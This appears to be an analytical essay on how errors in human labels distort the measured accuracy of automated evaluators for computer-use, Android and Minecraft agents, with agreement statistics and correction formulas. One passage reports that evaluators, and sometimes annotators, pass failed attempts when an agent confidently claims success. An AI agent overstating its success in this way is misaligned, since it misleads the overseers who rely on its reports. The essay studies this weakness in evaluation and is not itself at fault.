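Real agents differ in how hard they are to judge. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), pairs of graduate students agreed on 98.6% of the attempts by one computer-use agent, 97.7% of those by another and 89.2% of those by a third, EvoCUA-32B. The published kappas imply that annotators passed about 38% of EvoCUA-32B's attempts and roughly 5% and 11% of the other two agents' attempts. Annotators have little to disagree about when an agent's failures are obvious, so they may make more of their mistakes on the stronger agents.

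### How human verdicts became the standard

Annotators' errors also affect automated evaluators, because researchers usually check these models against human verdicts. The practice spread from chatbot evaluation. According to *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), work on MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena popularised it in 2023. In that work, GPT-4 matched people's preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time.

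Researchers who study web agents have tested automated evaluators by comparing their verdicts on trajectories with human verdicts. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* recounts that the evaluator for WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on websites, matched human verdicts on 85.3% of 300 tasks, about as often as people matched one another. In 2025 AgentRewardBench provided expert labels for 1,302 trajectories so that evaluators could be tested against them. The experts agreed with each other 89.3% of the time. No evaluator had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the attempts each one passed were failures according to the experts.

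People became the standard for automated evaluators because tasks that need an evaluator rarely have a dependable automatic check. Agreement between people then became the target, although a good evaluator can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), for example, used a model to label the reasons other models gave for their actions, and describes the 82.2% agreement between its two annotators as the "reference ceiling" for one set of labels.

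### What the 91.5 in *MCU* measures

Zheng and colleagues checked their Minecraft evaluator against the judgments of the 20 expert players who had passed the quiz. Each player spent an hour judging recordings from a collection of 500, which covered 60 tasks. Zheng and colleagues kept only the 236 comparisons that had a winner. They also collected 227 absolute ratings across about 50 tasks.

The evaluator uses GPT-4o, which first writes scoring criteria for the task. It then looks at one frame in every 30 (one every 1.5 seconds of play) and scores six aspects of the performance on a five-step scale from 0 to 1. In a comparison, the recording with the higher score wins.

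The paper's abstract gives the result as 91.5% alignment with human ratings, and its text calls the same figure an agreement rate. The table behind it lists F1 scores. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of the evaluator's positive answers that are right, with recall $R$, the share of true positives that it finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

An F1 score can differ from the agreement rate. Suppose the left-hand video is better in 80 of 100 comparisons. An evaluator that always answers "left" agrees with people 80% of the time, but its F1 score for "left" is 89%. If each side wins about half the time, a good evaluator's two figures will probably be close, so the agreement rate, which the paper does not report, may well be near 91.5%.

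The 91.5 is also an average over the six aspects. The score for task progress, which comes closest to measuring which agent did the job better, is 84. By type of task, the evaluator scored 100 on survival and exploration, 85 on building, 73 on mining and 62 on crafting. The rules about tools and materials matter most in mining and crafting. Two other models using the same method scored 80 and 73 on crafting, though each type of task had fewer than 50 comparisons on average.

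Leaving out ties probably helped the evaluator, because a clear winner is easier to spot. BASALT's annotators called 37% of their comparisons a draw, so ties could be a large share of the comparisons an evaluator would judge in a contest. *MCU* does not report how many ties it left out.

The absolute ratings provide a different check. For two of the six aspects, Zheng and colleagues report how strongly the evaluator's scores correlated with people's scores, and how strongly people's scores for the same recording correlated with each other.

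| Aspect | Evaluator and people | People and each other |
|---|---|---|
| Task progress | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Creativity | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The evaluator did worst on creativity here, although it had scored a perfect 100 on creativity in the comparisons. Perhaps few recordings showed any creativity, which made the comparisons with a winner easy. The players also agreed less about creativity than about progress, and their disagreement accounts for some of the evaluator's lower correlation.

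The evaluator's correlations are only 0.05 lower than people's for task progress and 0.06 lower for creativity, and even these gaps are uncertain. The published significance levels imply about 100 data points for task progress and 70 for creativity. With so few, the 95% confidence intervals for the evaluator's correlations run from about 0.69 to 0.85 for task progress and from 0.46 to 0.75 for creativity, and both include the corresponding figure for people.

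An evaluator could correlate more strongly with a player's ratings than the players' ratings do with each other, because a single player's score contains noise that an ideal evaluator's does not. If each rating consists of a view that all players share plus independent noise, an evaluator that captured the shared view perfectly would have a correlation of √0.83, or 0.91, with a single player's ratings of progress. The maximum for creativity would be 0.83.

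### A good evaluator can look worse than it is

The same thing happens with yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose an evaluator is right with probability $a$, an annotator is right with probability $h$, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree}) = ah + (1-a)(1-h)$$

If an evaluator is right 95% of the time and annotators are right 85% of the time, they will agree on 81.5% of pass/fail verdicts, assuming their errors are independent. Both will be right on 80.75% and both wrong on 0.75%. A reader who treats the human verdicts as correct will conclude that the evaluator is wrong almost one time in five, when it is wrong one time in twenty. Even a perfect evaluator would agree with these annotators only 85% of the time.

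Two of these annotators would agree with each other 74.5% of the time, less often than either agrees with the evaluator. This may be why the automated panel in *TraceDance* had a higher kappa with the annotators than the annotators had with each other.

A researcher who knows $h$ can work backwards to the evaluator's accuracy:

$$a = \frac{P(\text{agree}) - (1-h)}{2h - 1}$$

The estimate of the evaluator's accuracy depends heavily on $h$, the annotators' accuracy. Agreement of 81.5% implies that the evaluator is 95% accurate if the annotators are 85% accurate, but only 89% accurate if the annotators are 90% accurate. To use the formula, the researcher has to measure $h$ by testing annotators on examples with known answers.

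*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of errors in image benchmarks, used control images with known answers to test an annotator who was checking whether images had the right labels. The annotator never rejected a correct label but accepted 29% of the wrong ones. To correct for this, the researchers divided the share of labels the annotator had called wrong by 0.71, so a finding of 10% would become 14%. The annotator's overall accuracy of 86% would not have shown that every error went in the same direction. The 29% appears to come from only four mistakes on 14 wrong labels, so the correction is rough.

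When the evaluator and the annotators make the same mistakes, their agreement instead overstates the evaluator's accuracy. If both are 85% accurate and wrong about exactly the same trajectories, they agree 100% of the time. The 27 evaluators in *OSReward* tended to err in one direction, wrongly passing an attempt three times as often as they wrongly failed one. They relied more on the agent's written account than on the screenshots, so they could pass a failed attempt when the agent confidently claimed success. A majority vote of the top three beat the best one by only about a percentage point. If human annotators also believe such claims too readily, comparing an evaluator with them will not reveal its most common mistake.

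### Nine students and 931 attempts

Wang and colleagues tested evaluators on agents that operate Android phones. Nine graduate students, all experienced Android users, labelled 931 trajectories from six benchmarks as successes or failures. Two to four students judged each trajectory independently, and pairs of them agreed 88.4% of the time. The students settled disagreements by discussion.

If all the students were equally accurate and made independent errors, the agreement rate reveals how accurate they were. Two people with accuracy $h$ agree with probability $h^2 + (1-h)^2$, so

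$$h = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2 \times 0.884 - 1}}{2} \approx 0.938$$

or about 94%. Unequal skill makes little difference. Two annotators who were right 99% and 89% of the time would agree on 88.2% of trajectories, from which the formula would infer an accuracy of 93.7%, close to their true average of 94%.

Shared errors matter much more, because they count as agreement. Suppose 5% of the trajectories contain a trap that fools every student, such as a confirmation message for the wrong item. The students agree on all of those, so for overall agreement to be 88.4%, they must judge about 93.5% of the rest correctly. Their overall accuracy is then 88.8%, five points lower than the formula gives. Discussion would not correct the shared errors, since no student disagrees about them.

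One of the six benchmarks, AndroidWorld, also has an automatic checker that inspects the phone's state. It matched the students' final labels on 94.6% of 205 trajectories. The published figures imply 11 disagreements. In ten of them the students passed an attempt that the checker failed, and in one the reverse happened. Either lenient annotators or an overly strict checker would produce this split. Wang and colleagues treat the students' labels as correct when they score the checker, but they rely on the checker to measure how well newly trained agents perform.

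Errors in the human labels also make the evaluators' accuracy uncertain. Wang and colleagues tried six methods with five models each, and the 30 combinations matched the human labels on 76% to 91% of trajectories. Suppose 5% of the final labels are wrong. If the best evaluator's errors are independent of the labeling errors, its 90.9% agreement implies a true accuracy of about 95%. If it repeats every labeling error, its true accuracy is only 86%.

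Evaluator errors shifted agents by up to 13 places in a ranking of 24 entries (four agents on each of six benchmarks). How well an evaluator preserved the human ranking correlated strongly with its overall accuracy (0.89) but not with its precision (0.00). This fits the earlier calculation, in which passing too many attempts does not change the order if every agent benefits equally.

Wrong verdicts can do more damage in training, where an agent learns from each one. Wang and colleagues trained a phone agent four times, each with a different source of rewards. The agent's best success rate on the easier AndroidWorld tasks was 54.6% with the automatic checker. With three automated evaluators that had matched the human labels on 92.2%, 88.8% and 88.8% of trajectories, it was 45.4%, 42.6% and 39.9%, respectively.

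### Checking the labels again

Several researchers have re-examined human labels on agents' trajectories in 2026, with very different results.

| What researchers re-examined | Number | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates for the hard subset of *OSReward* | 373 trajectories | 18 labels corrected (5%) |
| All the trajectories kept for *LongRCA Bench* | 1,200 trajectories | 60 removed (5%) |
| A sample of "success" labels in AgentRewardBench | 30 trajectories | 8 judged to be failures (27%) |
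| Annotators' own verdicts in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* | About 205 verdicts | 34 changed (17%) |

The first figure is striking because senior reviewers had already settled every disagreement among the three annotators in *OSReward*. Even a few wrong labels matter when evaluators are close. The top three in *OSReward* scored 89.7%, 89.5% and 89.5%, so about two trajectories out of 1,019 separated the first from the other two. The second look concentrated on trajectories where the annotators had disagreed. A unanimous verdict was normally final, so most mistakes shared by all three would have gone unnoticed.

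The AgentRewardBench figure is the least certain. One expert re-examined only 30 trajectories, so the true share could be anywhere from about 14% to 44%. The expert also applied the new project's definition of success, so some of the eight may reflect a stricter standard. At least one was a plain annotator error, though, because the task was to find the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot and the agent had chosen a phone screenshot.

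*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* gives the clearest evidence of how annotators go wrong. A contractor's annotators practised on ten trajectories with known answers, then judged 106 attempts at tasks on websites, with two people judging nearly every attempt. They then saw the verdict and reasoning of the project's automated evaluator and could change their own verdicts. Of the 34 verdicts that changed, 31 went from success to failure.

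Many of these mistakes were shared. The annotators had initially disagreed about 22 attempts, and in each of those only one of them had recorded a "success" that could be withdrawn. So at least about nine of the 31 changes must have been to attempts that both annotators had passed, which a review of disagreements would have missed.

One annotator described the problem as "rewarding plausibility over verified completion". In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set all the right filters but chose a car that was not the cheapest on the page. In another, the agent listed the services available at some UPS parcel locations. The annotator accepted the list because these were normal UPS services, which gave them less reason to check than someone who knew nothing about UPS. They then went back to the screenshots and found that none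 of them showed these services.

The evaluator matched 79% of the annotators' verdicts before they saw its reasoning and 91% afterwards, because they changed some of their verdicts while its own stayed the same. The annotators may have deferred to the evaluator, since its explanations were detailed and nobody tested how they would respond to a persuasive but mistaken one. But they did not simply copy it, because it had marked as failures 35% of the attempts that they still counted as successes.
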